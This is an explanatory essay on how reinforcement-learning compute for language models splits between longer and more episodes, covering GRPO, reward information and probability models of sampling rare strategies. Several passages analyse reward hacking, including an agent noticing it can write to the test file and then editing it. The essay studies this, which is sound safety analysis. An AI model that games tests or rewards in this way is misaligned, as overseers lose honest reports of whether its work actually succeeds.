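# Longer episodes versus more episodes in reinforcement-learning compute growth

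## What an episode is and where the compute of a training run goes

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own attempts. The model tries a task, a scoring procedure grades the attempt, and the training algorithm makes better-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models apply RL after pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in existing text. The model being trained is called the *policy*, a rule that gives a probability to each possible next token or action. An *episode*, which many papers call a rollout, is one complete attempt at a task, from prompt to final reward. Its *trajectory* is the sequence of tokens, actions and observations it produces.

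RL used to take a small share of training compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the RL compute of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, at 3.75% of its pre-training compute. The paper also reports a more than tenfold rise in RL compute from OpenAI's o1 to o3, and a similar rise from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord interpreted xAI's launch chart for Grok 4 as showing that RL used about as much compute as pre-training, and guessed that the other leading developers were close to that ratio.

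### The dispute over exploration

Researchers disagree about how this growth affects behaviour, but they agree that RL can directly reinforce only what the policy samples. *Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026), a robotics paper, makes the general point that a policy gets beyond its current behaviour only by producing episodes unlike the ones it already favours. A strategy that never occurs in training earns no reward, however much it would have earned. Its probability can still change, because all behaviours share the same weights, but no reward directly raises it.

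Some people find this reassuring. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on what RL selects for, says it is likely that many current models finish training without learning various reward hacks (ways of scoring well by exploiting flaws in the grading) because they never tried them, but it doesn't count the hacks missed. If that is right, limited sampling protects against a wider class of *low-prior strategies*, which are ways of earning reward that the policy would very rarely try before training. These presumably include some of the most extreme strategies.

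However, more compute also allows more samples. A strategy with a one-in-a-million chance per episode will probably be missing from a run of ten thousand episodes and will almost certainly appear in a run of a hundred million. The same essay predicts that pre-training will have less influence as developers apply more RL. *Physics of RL* presents a mathematical toy model of the process in which reasoning aimed explicitly at reward can start out rarer and still dominate by the end, given enough extra diversity in training. But the model varies the number of different environments, so it supports the view that broader training can overcome a low prior and provides little evidence about the effect of ten times as many attempts at the same tasks.

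One objection to the reply is that longer episodes may absorb the compute. In *How well does RL scale* (2025), the forum discussion of Ord's essay, Jacob Hilton observed that if each episode ends in a single pass-or-fail reward, the information per unit of compute falls as episodes lengthen. Ord answered with DeepSeek's training chart, which shows responses growing steadily longer, and calculated that under such growth the number of training steps rises only as the square root of compute. So a run that uses a hundred times more compute may include far fewer than a hundred times as many attempts. It is harder to tell whether the run also has fewer chances to produce something new, since a long attempt has more points at which the model can do something unusual.

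### One batch, from task to weight update

The usual algorithm in this literature is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how GRPO was used to train R1-Zero in enough detail to follow one batch from start to finish.

Each *training step*, meaning one update of the policy's weights, began with 32 questions in subjects such as mathematics and coding. The policy generated a *group* of 16 episodes for each question, so a step used 512 episodes. It sampled at temperature 1, which means it drew each token at random according to the probabilities it had assigned. The episodes in a group differed only because of this randomness.

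A program then scored each episode. *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook (Verma, 2026), lists unit tests, exact-match checks on the answer, and numerical overlap scores as typical scoring programs for this kind of training. R1-Zero received one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting its reasoning inside the prescribed tags, but the reasoning steps themselves were not graded.

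Next comes the comparison that gives the method its name. The algorithm turns each reward *r* into an advantage *A* by measuring it against the rest of its group:

*A = (r − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation*

Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If four of the sixteen episodes succeed, each success gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If only one succeeds, it gets about +3.9 and each failure about −0.3 (own arithmetic from the formula). A success therefore gets more weight when it is rare. But if all sixteen fail or all sixteen succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the comparison. This matters to the exploration dispute because a rare strategy has to appear at least once in some group, and earn a higher reward than other episodes there, before the algorithm can favour it.

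Finally, the trainer updates the weights, raising the probability of the tokens in episodes with positive advantage and lowering it for the others. Every token in an episode carries the same advantage, regardless of how much it contributed to the result. A clipping rule limits the effect of large probability changes in each update. DeepSeek-AI also added a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the policy and refreshed that copy every 400 steps.

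In practice, an update may use episodes generated by older weights. DeepSeek-AI generated 8,192 episodes at a time and split them into 16 batches, one for each update, so the last update used episodes from weights that were 15 updates old (own arithmetic). Its paper confusingly calls the whole generation phase a "rollout". Khatri and colleagues ran generation and training on separate sets of processors (GPUs) and let training get up to eight steps ahead of generation.

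### A chain of thought and an agent's episode

The R1-Zero episode is the simple case. The policy receives a question, writes one continuous stretch of reasoning (a chain of thought) and gives an answer, with no outside input after the prompt. Khatri and colleagues allowed 12,288 tokens for thinking and 2,048 for the solution in most of their runs, and cut off reasoning that exceeded its limit.

A coding agent asked to fix a bug might open a file, read it, run the tests, look at the error, edit two lines and run the tests again. Each exchange, in which the policy acts and the environment returns a result, is a *turn*, and an agent's episode can contain hundreds of them. The reward may still arrive only at the end. For example, the simplified coding agent in *The behavioral selection model* gets a single reward, the number of test cases passed plus a score from a reward model (a second network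 trained to grade outputs). Each action also changes what the policy sees next, so a file deleted in one turn is missing in later turns.

*Episode length* can mean either the tokens the policy generates or all the tokens in the trajectory, including file contents and error messages from the environment. Training normally leaves the environment's tokens out of the update because the policy did not choose them. An agent that writes 10,000 tokens and reads 90,000 has an episode length of 10,000 by the first measure and 100,000 by the second, so a reported episode length means little unless the reader knows which measure was used.

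### The accounting identity

For any run, once the definition of a token is fixed,

**compute = episodes × tokens per episode × cost per token**

where the last two terms are averages over the run. It holds by definition. Comparing two runs turns it into a statement about growth factors:

**growth in episodes = growth in compute ÷ (growth in episode length × growth in cost per token)**

If compute grows tenfold, episodes become five times as long, and the compute per token stays the same, the number of episodes only doubles, since 10 ÷ (5 × 1) = 2. If episodes became ten times as long, their number would not grow, and if they became twenty times as long, it would halve (own arithmetic).

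Some studies measure compute without counting episode length. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) defines sampling compute as the number of problems per batch, times the episodes per problem, times the number of updates, which equals the total number of episodes. It uses this measure because nobody can reliably predict before a run how many tokens the model will generate, and it reports that its advice on allocation is much the same when compute is measured in tokens. The measure is sensible for planning a run, but it hides the quantity at issue in the exploration dispute, because two runs with equal "compute" in this sense can differ severalfold in actual compute if one has longer episodes.

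The main part of the compute per token is proportional to the model's active parameters, the weights that take part in processing a given token. A dense model uses all of its weights for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model routes each token through a few of many sub-networks and so uses only a fraction. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, the convention behind the 6·N·D formula (N parameters, D tokens) that Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) uses for its compute figures. About two of the six are in the forward pass, which computes the prediction, and four are in the backward pass, which works out how to change the weights. Generating a token needs only a forward pass, so it takes about two. An RL run does both, so a token that the policy generates once and trains on once takes about eight operations per active parameter,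 or 64 billion for a dense model with 8 billion parameters (own arithmetic). A reference copy adds another forward pass.

Attention, the operation by which a model relates each token to the ones before it, adds to this compute. The amount it adds per token rises with the length of the context. In an 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers, each 4,096 units wide, and ordinary full attention, attention uses as much compute per token as the parameters do at a context of about 30,000 tokens. If the fivefold lengthening in the example above runs from 6,000 to 30,000 tokens, the average compute per token rises by about 36%, and the number of episodes grows by a factor of 1.5 instead of 2 (own arithmetic, ignoring the prompt). Some newer designs reduce this rise by using full attention in only a minority of layers. The rise tends to affect agents more, because tool outputs also fill the context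 and the model has to process them even though it did not write them.

The GPU-hours needed for a given number of operations also depend on how much of a chip's peak speed is used. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that pre-training uses 15–35% of peak speed and RL only 5–20%, because generating text keeps the hardware less busy. At the midpoints of those ranges, an operation in RL takes twice as much chip time as one in pre-training (own arithmetic). These figures are modelling assumptions, not measurements, but they are reason enough to check whether a claimed tenfold increase refers to operations, chip time or money.

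### Episodes, distinct trajectories and decision points

The identity gives the number of episodes, not the number of different things the policy tried. *Deep Dense Exploration for LLM Reinforcement Learning via Pivot-Driven Resampling* (2026) illustrates the difference with a small branching tree. Reaching one particular deep state takes three choices, with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so only 3.2% of episodes from the root get there. Most extra episodes revisit branches that the policy has already visited many times. Restarting one choice further down the tree raises the figure to 8% without changing the policy.

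The number of *distinct* trajectories in a run depends on what counts as a difference. Two chains of thought of several thousand tokens will almost never match word for word, so nearly every episode is new if wording counts. Sorted by method of solution, the sixteen episodes may fall into two kinds. Raising the sampling temperature is the standard way to get more variety, but *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) warns that it can produce actions that differ only on the surface. *Coverage* is the share of tasks, or of possible strategies, that sampling reaches at least once. *Behavioural novelty* is the appearance in training of a kind of behaviour the policy has not shown before, rather than a new wording of an old one.

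Chances for novelty could be counted in episodes, tokens or *decision points*. Episodes are the natural unit if a chance means a fresh start with its own reward. Token counts track compute use, and each token is a separate draw from the policy, but most draws do something routine, such as finishing a word or closing a bracket. Decision points are an intermediate unit. They are places in an episode where the policy could plausibly have continued differently in a way that changes what happens next, such as choosing a proof method or deciding whether to open the file that holds the tests. A single long agent episode may contain many decision points, depending on the task and how strongly the policy already favors particular choices.

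Designers of training algorithms face a similar choice when they decide how much weight each episode gets in an update. Khatri and colleagues compared averaging the training signal within each episode first, within each prompt first, and over all tokens in the batch at once. Averaging within each episode first gives a 10,000-token episode the same weight as a 1,000-token one, while averaging over all tokens gives it ten times the weight. Averaging by prompt reached the highest ceiling in pass rates on mathematics problems. The researchers did not test for new kinds of behaviour.

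## How episode counts grow when episodes lengthen during training

The accounting identity doesn't specify how fast episodes lengthen during a run. Ord and Hilton worked out a simple case in the forum discussion of Ord's essay, starting from the separate question of why RL seems to need so much more compute than other methods for the same improvement.

Ord restated his position in a November 2025 paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* The paper relies mainly on two charts that OpenAI published with o1. The first plots the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, against the compute it uses to answer (inference compute). Using 100 times more inference compute raises the score from about 20% to about 80%. The second plots the score against RL training compute and is half as steep, so Ord estimated that the same gain would take 10,000 times more RL compute. He combined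 this with two older estimates, according to which 1,000 times more inference compute is worth about as much as 100 times more training compute. By this estimate, RL compute has to grow a millionfold to match a hundredfold increase in pre-training compute. A million is 100 cubed, so Hilton described RL, on Ord's figures, as a power of 3 worse than pre-training.

Ord added that such poor scaling is consistent with how little information RL provides per unit of compute, by his estimate less than a ten-thousandth of what pre-training provides. Hilton objected that a constant inefficiency can't explain a shallower slope. The charts plot compute on a logarithmic scale, so a constant factor of 10,000 shifts the curve four powers of ten to the right without changing its slope. The slope would be shallower only if the inefficiency grew during training.

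Hilton suggested three ways this could happen. A model that nearly always succeeds learns less from each result, though he wasn't sure that this hurts RL more than pre-training. A model can also overfit to its training tasks, so less of what it learns helps on the benchmark, but better data would reduce that. Episodes also get longer, which he thought clearly counted against RL. Overall, he guessed that RL would be a power of 1.5 to 2 worse than pre-training, and perhaps closer than that if developers kept episode length fixed. In Ord's terms, a power of 1.5 to 2 means that matching a hundredfold increase in pre-training would take 1,000 to 10,000 times more RL compute instead of a million times (own arithmetic).

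The slopes are uncertain. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, objects that he read them off a handful of points on charts without numbers on the compute axis. Ord's paper reproduces a version with relative numbers, which confirms that the axes span a factor of about 100, but the points are still few. Epoch AI also notes that in one published comparison, at much smaller scale, a newer RL recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO. So the slope may depend on the algorithm as much as on anything inherent in RL. The relation between compute and episode count doesn't depend on these charts.

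### The power law

Suppose that the episode generated after *E* others has a length proportional to *E^k*. With *k* = 0 the length stays constant, and with *k* = 1 it grows in a straight line. Suppose also that every token takes the same amount of compute. Total compute *C* is then proportional to the sum of all the lengths so far:

*C ∝ 1^k + 2^k + … + E^k ≈ E^(k+1) ÷ (k+1)*

Solving for the number of episodes gives

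**E ∝ C^(1/(k+1))**

With *k* = 1, compute grows as the square of the episode count, so a run with 100 times the compute has 10 times as many episodes, which are on average 10 times as long. This is Ord's square-root relationship, and Hilton gave the general rule.

Ord used the result to explain the shallow slope. If capability grows with the logarithm of the number of training steps, and steps grow only as the square root of compute, then each tenfold increase in compute brings half the gain it would bring at constant length. This accounts for a factor of 2 in the exponent and leaves a factor of 1.5 unexplained. Ord warned that the calculation involved a couple of large assumptions. For example, it treats a training step as equally instructive whether its episodes are 500 or 9,000 tokens long, and nobody in the thread offered evidence for that.

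The horizontal axis of the length curve in *DeepSeek-R1* counts training steps, each of 512 episodes. Ord's comment misreads these steps as single episodes, so it describes the average length as rising from 500 to about 9,000 tokens over 8,000 episodes, or roughly one token per episode. The rise actually took about 4.1 million episodes, or about 480 episodes per additional token (own arithmetic). The square-root relationship still holds as long as the batch size stays the same, because the number of episodes is then proportional to the number of steps.

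The starting length also affects how episode counts grow. In a pure power law, episodes grow from almost nothing, but R1-Zero's started at about 500 tokens, and length is nearly constant until the growth is large compared with that. The square root therefore fits best late in a run, when the length growth that produces it is hardest to sustain. On a straight line through Ord's two readings, a hundredfold increase in compute from step 100 allows 28 times as many steps. From step 8,000 it allows 10.5 times as many, close to the tenfold increase that the square root predicts (own arithmetic). However, the average episode at the end of that second stretch would be about 90,000 tokens long, and DeepSeek's highest limit for any episode in the run was 65,536.

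So far every token has cost the same. If episodes become so long that attention dominates, the compute for one episode grows as the square of its length. Summing *E^(2k)* instead of *E^k* gives

**E ∝ C^(1/(2k+1))**

For *k* = 1, the number of episodes grows as the cube root of compute, so 100 times the compute gives fewer than five times the episodes. The table shows the growth for a hundredfold increase in compute under both assumptions (own arithmetic).

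| Length exponent *k* | Episodes, constant compute per token | Average length, constant compute per token | Episodes, attention dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant length) | 100× | 1× | 100× |
| 0.5 | 22× | 4.6× | 10× |
| 1 (straight line) | 10× | 10× | 4.6× |
| 2 | 4.6× | 22× | 2.5× |

Real runs fall somewhere between the two episode columns. A run of the 8-billion-parameter model described earlier stays near the first column if its episodes are a few thousand tokens long, because attention adds little compute at that length. Agents with very long contexts may get closer to the second. Long episodes look worse again when compute is measured in chip time instead of operations. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that the speed of reading from memory limits generation at long sequence lengths.

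The power law limits the number of episodes but not the amount of sampling within them. With constant compute per token, total tokens grow a hundredfold in every row of the table. Even when attention dominates and *k* = 1, tokens grow about 22-fold, while episodes grow less than fivefold (own arithmetic). Someone who thinks new behaviour depends on the number of tokens sampled or decision points has no reason to accept square-root growth in episodes as a limit on it.

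### How much a pass-or-fail reward can tell the trainer

Hilton's case against long episodes depends on information. One bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. If an episode ends in a single pass-or-fail reward and the policy passes with probability *p*, the reward carries on average

*H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)* bits.

This reaches its maximum of one bit at *p* = 0.5 and falls towards zero as the result becomes predictable in either direction. At a 10% pass rate it is 0.47 bits, so the trainer gets one bit per 43,000 tokens if episodes are 20,000 tokens long, and one bit per 430,000 tokens if they lengthen to 200,000 (own arithmetic). Total information is at most one bit per episode, so under the power law with *k* = 1 this bound also grows only as the square root of compute.

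The pass rate usually also changes during a run. If episodes become ten times as long while the pass rate rises from 10% to 50%, the information per token falls by a factor of 4.7 instead of 10 (own arithmetic). Above 50%, further increases in the pass rate reduce the information per token.

Ord compared RL with pre-training in an earlier essay, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. In pre-training, a model gets a signal from every token. Ord estimated this signal at no more than 16 bits per token at the start, when the model cannot yet predict which of tens of thousands of possible tokens comes next, and about 3 bits for most of training. For RL on reasoning tasks, he assumed episodes of more than 10,000 tokens, which give less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. For long agent tasks, he guessed that episodes have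 a million output tokens, which give less than one bit per million tokens.

These are upper limits on what a model could learn, as Ord made clear. He also noted that a reward with partial credit could carry more than one bit, though he doubted that a model could extract more than a few useful bits.

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* reports that R1-Zero trained on 5.3 million episodes. At one bit each, it received at most 5.3 million bits, or about two-thirds of a megabyte (own arithmetic for the conversion). The lab reasoned that a model needs little capacity to absorb so little information, and tested this with LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of additional ones. On mathematics problems, the smallest LoRA setting matched full training. With 10,000 problems and 32 episodes for each, the rewards provided at most 320,000 bits, and LoRA trained about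 3 million additional weights.

Average information per episode can be misleading when the event of interest is rare. If a strategy succeeds once in a million episodes and everything else fails, the reward carries about 0.00002 bits per episode on average. But the one success carries about 20 bits (own arithmetic), using the standard formula −log₂ *P* for the surprise in an event of probability *P*. The one-bit limit therefore doesn't apply to that success, which is the event the exploration dispute is about. Nearly all of the expected information comes from the few episodes where the strategy appears.

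### Whether bits measure capability

Another commenter in the thread doubted that the number of bits entering the weights has much to do with capability. By the information argument, perhaps a millionth of the information in o3's weights came from RL. Yet the improvement from GPT-4o, an earlier model without that training, to o3 was clearly much more than a millionth of o3's capability. The commenter thought this would hold even excluding the benefit of longer thinking.

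*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) makes the objection hard to dismiss. The researchers used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, changing only 13 parameters, which took up 26 bytes (208 bits). The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 76% to 91%. Ordinary supervised training of the same 13 parameters reached 83%. The run used 7,500 problems, with four episodes for each and three passes through the data, so the model received at most 90,000 bits of reward and stored at most 208 (own arithmetic).

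The 15-point gain probably overstates the method's effect, since the untrained model scored 88% on GSM8K in a second set of runs in the same paper. The harder benchmarks in that set are better evidence. Training 13 parameters raised the average over six mathematics tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion (own arithmetic). Morris and colleagues also mention that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pre-training. This weakens the result as evidence about learning new mathematics, but it suggests why so few bits were enough, since the training may have mostly selected among abilities the model already had.

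*Leveraged Learning* (Chernowitz, 2026) uses a small example to show how prior knowledge lets a learner gain more from each bit. The learner has to discover a rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each of two inputs. If all four possible rules seem equally likely, it needs both answers, at one bit each. If it already knows that the two outputs differ, only two rules remain, and the answer for one input also determines the other. The learner then receives one bit but removes two bits of uncertainty about the answers. Chernowitz calls this ratio leverage. Pre-training plausibly gives a language model a great deal of leverage, but the example concerns an idealised learner and does not measure the leverage of a real one.

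*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, a July 2026 reply to Ord's line of reasoning, emphasises the content of the information a model learns from. Most of the information in pre-training concerns details that don't affect whether the model can do a task, such as the exact wording of a sentence. An RL reward carries very little information, but all of it concerns success. The essay cites a comparison that keeps the data the same. Supervised training on a model's own successful episodes gets a signal from every token, so it should easily beat RL judging by bits alone, but in practice it does worse. The essay is openly speculative, and it accepts that RL provides few bits. It argues that RL can make a strong model much better at a task it sometimes manages, but couldn't teach a language from scratch. It adds that RL on language models mostly doesn't have to explore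 yet, because pre-training supplies the range of behaviours and developers fill gaps with more data of the right kind.

So bits per token are a poor guide to how much a model improves. They are also a weak reason to expect that a run won't learn low-prior strategies. Singling out a one-in-a-million strategy takes about 20 bits, and R1-Zero's ceiling was 5.3 million bits (own arithmetic). The scarce resource is still episodes in which the strategy occurs and earns a reward.

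### When length departs from the power law

The derivation describes a single run in which the policy gradually learns to write more. The exploration dispute is mostly about successive generations of models, and a new run may start from a model that already writes long chains of thought. Episode length could then stay constant during the run, and the episode count would grow in proportion to compute, even though every episode was longer than in the previous generation. Comparing generations requires the average length in each run and the accounting identity. Between generations, the episode count grows as the square root of compute only if average length does too.

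The public figures don't settle whether episode length follows the square-root rule. According to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, the first version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on an AIME problem and the May 2025 version used about 23,000. Under the rule, that increase would correspond to 3.7 times the compute (own arithmetic), but Ord gives no compute figures for the two versions. The token counts are also from test time, and training episodes may differ in length.

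A change of task can have a much larger effect than gradual lengthening. If a developer moves from Ord's 10,000-token reasoning episodes to his million-token agent episodes, length grows a hundredfold. A hundredfold increase in compute then yields the same number of episodes as before, or fewer if attention raises the compute per token (own arithmetic). Ord's million-token figure is a guess, based on the 16 million tokens that the evaluation organisation METR allowed o3 for each task in one of its test suites. But the example shows that square-root growth in the number of episodes isn't the worst case. Developers choose their tasks, and *k* describes only the lengthening that happens without a change of task.

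Episode length can also stop growing or fall. Developers can cap it, and once most episodes reach the cap, *k* is effectively zero and further compute goes into more episodes. They can also train for brevity. *IAPO* (2026), for example, estimates how much each token contributes to the correct answer and uses this to train models towards shorter but still accurate reasoning. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. It also found that reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, took OpenAI's o4-mini about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 about 5 million that December.

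That comparison holds accuracy fixed, which isn't the case during training. A developer whose model needs fewer tokens for old problems can move on to harder ones, and Epoch AI agrees with Ord that harder tasks often require more steps. The figures show that length isn't tied to capability, but not that average training episodes have become shorter.

Hilton noted that controlling episode length might remedy the poor exponent, but that developers have less reason to do it when data is scarcer than compute. A developer with few good tasks gains little from sampling each one many more times, and may do better to let the model think for longer. As RL takes up more of the total budget, compute becomes the tighter constraint and shorter episodes become more attractive. But when Thinking Machines Lab limited episodes to 8,192 tokens in its larger experiments to save time, it accepted that performance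 would be lower than with longer reasoning.

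## What probability theory says about finding and reinforcing a rare strategy

How often a run samples a rare strategy depends on where in an episode the strategy can begin. For example, two runs could each contain ten million decision points, one with a million episodes of 10 decision points and the other with ten thousand episodes of 1,000. Three simple models of how a strategy arises lead to three different answers about which run samples it more often. In each model, *E* is the number of episodes and *D* is the number of decision points per episode.

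### Three models of discovery

In Model A, the policy picks its strategy once, at the start, and keeps to it. A model might decide to attack a geometry problem with coordinates, for example. If it picks the rare strategy with probability *p*, the expected number of finds is

**A: p × E**

Episode length doesn't appear in the formula. Theorists often work with something close to this model. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, treat a complete response as one action, so the expected number of responses needed to see an optimal one is 1 divided by its probability. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) has the policy draw one solution strategy per attempt. (RLVR is RL with verifiable rewards, meaning rewards that a program can check.)

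In Model B, the strategy can begin at any decision point, with probability *q* each time. A coding agent might open the file that holds the tests after any failed attempt. The expected number of finds is

**B: q × E × D**

Only the total number of decision points matters here, however the run divides them into episodes.

In Model C, the strategy needs *m* separate unlikely choices in the same episode. The agent might have to notice that it can write to the test file, and later decide to edit it. If each choice has probability *q* at every decision point, the expected number of finds is about

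**C: E × (D choose m) × q^m**

where "*D* choose *m*" is the number of ways to place *m* choices among *D* points. For two choices it is *D*(*D* − 1) ÷ 2, so a hundred times as many decision points gives roughly ten thousand times as many pairs.

The table applies the formulas to the two runs (own arithmetic). The probabilities are arbitrary, so only the comparison between the two columns of results matters.

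| Model | Probability | A million episodes of 10 | Ten thousand episodes of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: chosen once | *p* = 0.00001 | 10 | 0.1 |
| B: can begin anywhere | *q* = 0.0001 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| C: two unlikely choices | *q* = 0.0001 | 0.45 | about 50 |

With three unlikely choices instead of two, the expected number of finds is 0.00012 for more episodes and 1.7 for longer episodes, a factor of about 14,000 (own arithmetic).

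Under the square-root rule from the previous section, a hundredfold increase in compute gives ten times as many episodes, each ten times as long. If decision points grow in proportion to tokens, the number of finds grows 10-fold under Model A, 100-fold under Model B and about 1,000-fold under Model C with two choices. If episode length stays constant, the number grows 100-fold under all three (own arithmetic). Longer episodes therefore slow discovery only under Model A, where the policy picks its strategy at the start.

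Model A assumes that *p* is the same in short and long episodes. Longer episodes may not lower *p*, even if small errors at each token multiply. In the test task in *The Coverage Principle* (2025), models produced good responses often enough, at a range of lengths, for sampling several and keeping the best to work. The paper does show, however, that the gap between a model's distribution and the true one, measured over whole sequences, generally grows with length.

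Model C favors long episodes because it allows the unlikely choices to come almost anywhere. If each has to come at one particular point, the expected number of finds is *E* × *q^m*, which is 0.01 for the short episodes and 0.0001 for the long ones (own arithmetic). The strictest case is a task where every step has to be right. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, study a model that must produce the one correct sequence of *N* tokens, with *k* options for each. Random guessing succeeds with probability *k*^−*N*. They prove that training on a final reward alone may need a number of attempts exponential in *N* to learn responses that the base model has almost no chance of producing. A reward that checks the response after every token removes this exponential growth. With ten options at each of six positions, random guessing takes a million attempts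 on average if only the full answer earns a reward, but about 60 checks if each position is rewarded separately (own arithmetic).

### Correlated choices

The models so far treat choices as independent. The averages for Models A and B hold without this assumption, but the chance of at least one find and the average for Model C depend on it. Choices within a real episode share a prompt and a growing history, so an agent that settled on a cautious approach in its third turn is probably still cautious in its thirtieth.

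Survey statisticians face the same problem when they sample in clusters. Interviewing a thousand people in one village reveals less about a country than interviewing a thousand people spread across it. The standard correction is the design effect, 1 + (*D* − 1)*ρ*, where *D* is the cluster size and *ρ* is the correlation between two members of the same cluster. Dividing the cluster size by the design effect gives the effective number of independent observations:

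*effective choices = D ÷ (1 + (D − 1)ρ)*

If each episode is treated as a cluster of choices with a correlation *ρ* of 0.1, an episode with 1,000 choices counts as about 10 independent choices, and one with 10 choices counts as about 5. The ten thousand long episodes then contain about 99,000 effective choices, and the million short ones about 5.3 million. An episode of any length counts as at most 1/*ρ*, or 10, independent choices (own arithmetic).

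This is only an analogy, because the design effect describes the precision of a survey average, not the chance of finding something rare. But an example gives a similar result. Suppose one episode in a thousand puts the policy in a state where the unlikely choice has a probability of 0.1 at every decision point, and in all other episodes the probability is zero. The average probability is still 0.0001, and the correlation between choices in the same episode comes to 0.1. Both runs contain about 1,000 uses of the strategy, but these are spread over about 650 episodes in the short-episode run and only about 10 in the long-episode run, with about 100 uses in each of the 10 (own arithmetic).

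The same example reverses the result for Model C. If both unlikely choices depend on the same frame of mind, about 264 of the short episodes contain the pair, compared with about 10 of the long ones (own arithmetic). Long episodes had a large advantage under Model C because unrelated choices could combine by chance. When all the choices depend on a single event at the start, Models B and C behave much like Model A.

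The uniform correlation of 0.1 is invented, and it may understate the value of long episodes. Choices close together in an episode are probably more alike than choices far apart, and an unexpected error message can put an agent in a situation that its early decisions did little to shape. How much longer episodes help discovery depends on how often this happens.

### From being sampled to being reinforced

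A strategy can occur in training without gaining anything from it, since GRPO needs a group with both successes and failures. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, who trained agents to carry out tasks in simulated everyday apps, give the chance of such a group. If each of *n* episodes succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

**P(mixed group) = 1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n**

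The two subtracted terms are the chance that all succeed and the chance that all fail. For a hard task with *p* = 0.05, the chance of a mixed group, with both successes and failures, is 34% for groups of 8 and 81% for groups of 32. If only a one-in-a-million strategy can solve the task, about one in every 31,000 groups of 32 is mixed (own arithmetic).

Larger groups don't produce more finds from the same total number of episodes. When success is very rare, the chance that a group is mixed is close to *n* × *p*, as *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also notes. Doubling the group size doubles this chance but halves the number of groups, so the number of mixed groups stays at about *p* × *E*. Larger groups do give each find more weight. Pu and colleagues show that a lone success in a group of *n* gets an advantage of √(*n* − 1), which is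 2.6 for groups of 8 and 5.6 for groups of 32. They suspect that some earlier researchers found hard tasks harmful and dropped them because this signal is usually absent but very strong when it appears.

The advantage a success receives also depends on how many other episodes in its group succeed. If *k* of the *n* episodes succeed, each success gets an advantage of √((*n* − *k*) ÷ *k*), whichever strategy it used. In a group of 32 where 15 ordinary attempts and one strange one succeed, all 16 get an advantage of 1. A pass-or-fail reward therefore favours a strange strategy most on tasks where the ordinary ones fail. A developer who adds harder tasks may do more to reinforce such strategies than one who adds episodes on tasks the policy has mastered.

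An average success rate can hide how many attempts the hardest tasks need. Huang and colleagues measure coverage by averaging 1/*p* over prompts, where *p* is the probability of success on a prompt and 1/*p* is the average number of attempts needed to get a first success. If one prompt has a success probability of 0.5 and another has 0.0001, the average success rate is about 25%, but the average number of attempts needed is 5,001 (own arithmetic).

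Long episodes also make it harder to assign credit, because all the policy's tokens share the episode's advantage. If only one of a thousand choices affected the outcome, the other 999 still get the same push. Over many episodes, irrelevant choices appear about equally often in successes and failures, so their pushes tend to cancel, but after a single success nothing has cancelled. Suppose each irrelevant choice has a 50% chance of appearing in any successful episode. With nine irrelevant choices, about one will have appeared in all of the first three successes by luck. With 999, it takes ten successes to get down to about one (own arithmetic). These figures assume an ideal learner that eliminates candidates one by one, and gradient updates are probably less efficient.

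An ordinary mistake elsewhere in an episode can also prevent the strategy from being rewarded. Suppose each of the other decisions has a 0.5% chance of ruining the episode. An episode with 10 decision points then avoids such a mistake about 95% of the time, and one with 1,000 about 0.7% of the time. Of the 1,000 finds that Model B predicts for each run, about 950 would be rewarded in the short episodes and about 7 in the long ones (own arithmetic). When a group contains both rewarded and unrewarded episodes, the algorithm would slightly discourage the strategy in the finds that went unrewarded. Agents that can notice and repair their mistakes lose far fewer rewards, so the size of this loss depends on the task and the policy's skill.

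### Why the number of updates matters

Once a run has found and rewarded a rare strategy, the algorithm still has to raise its probability many times over. Log-odds, ln(*P* ÷ (1 − *P*)), are a convenient scale for this, because multiplying the odds by a constant adds a constant to the log-odds. The unit is the nat, and an update that adds 0.1 nats multiplies the odds by about 1.1. A probability of one in a million is −13.8 nats and even odds are 0, so the climb takes

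*13.8 ÷ 0.1 ≈ 138 updates*

For most of this time, the reward curve barely rises. The strategy occurs in one episode in a thousand after 69 updates and in 9% of episodes after 115, then reaches 50% in only 23 more (own arithmetic). A flat reward curve is therefore weak evidence that nothing is changing. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) offers a detailed theory of such plateaus and jumps in training with outcome-only rewards.

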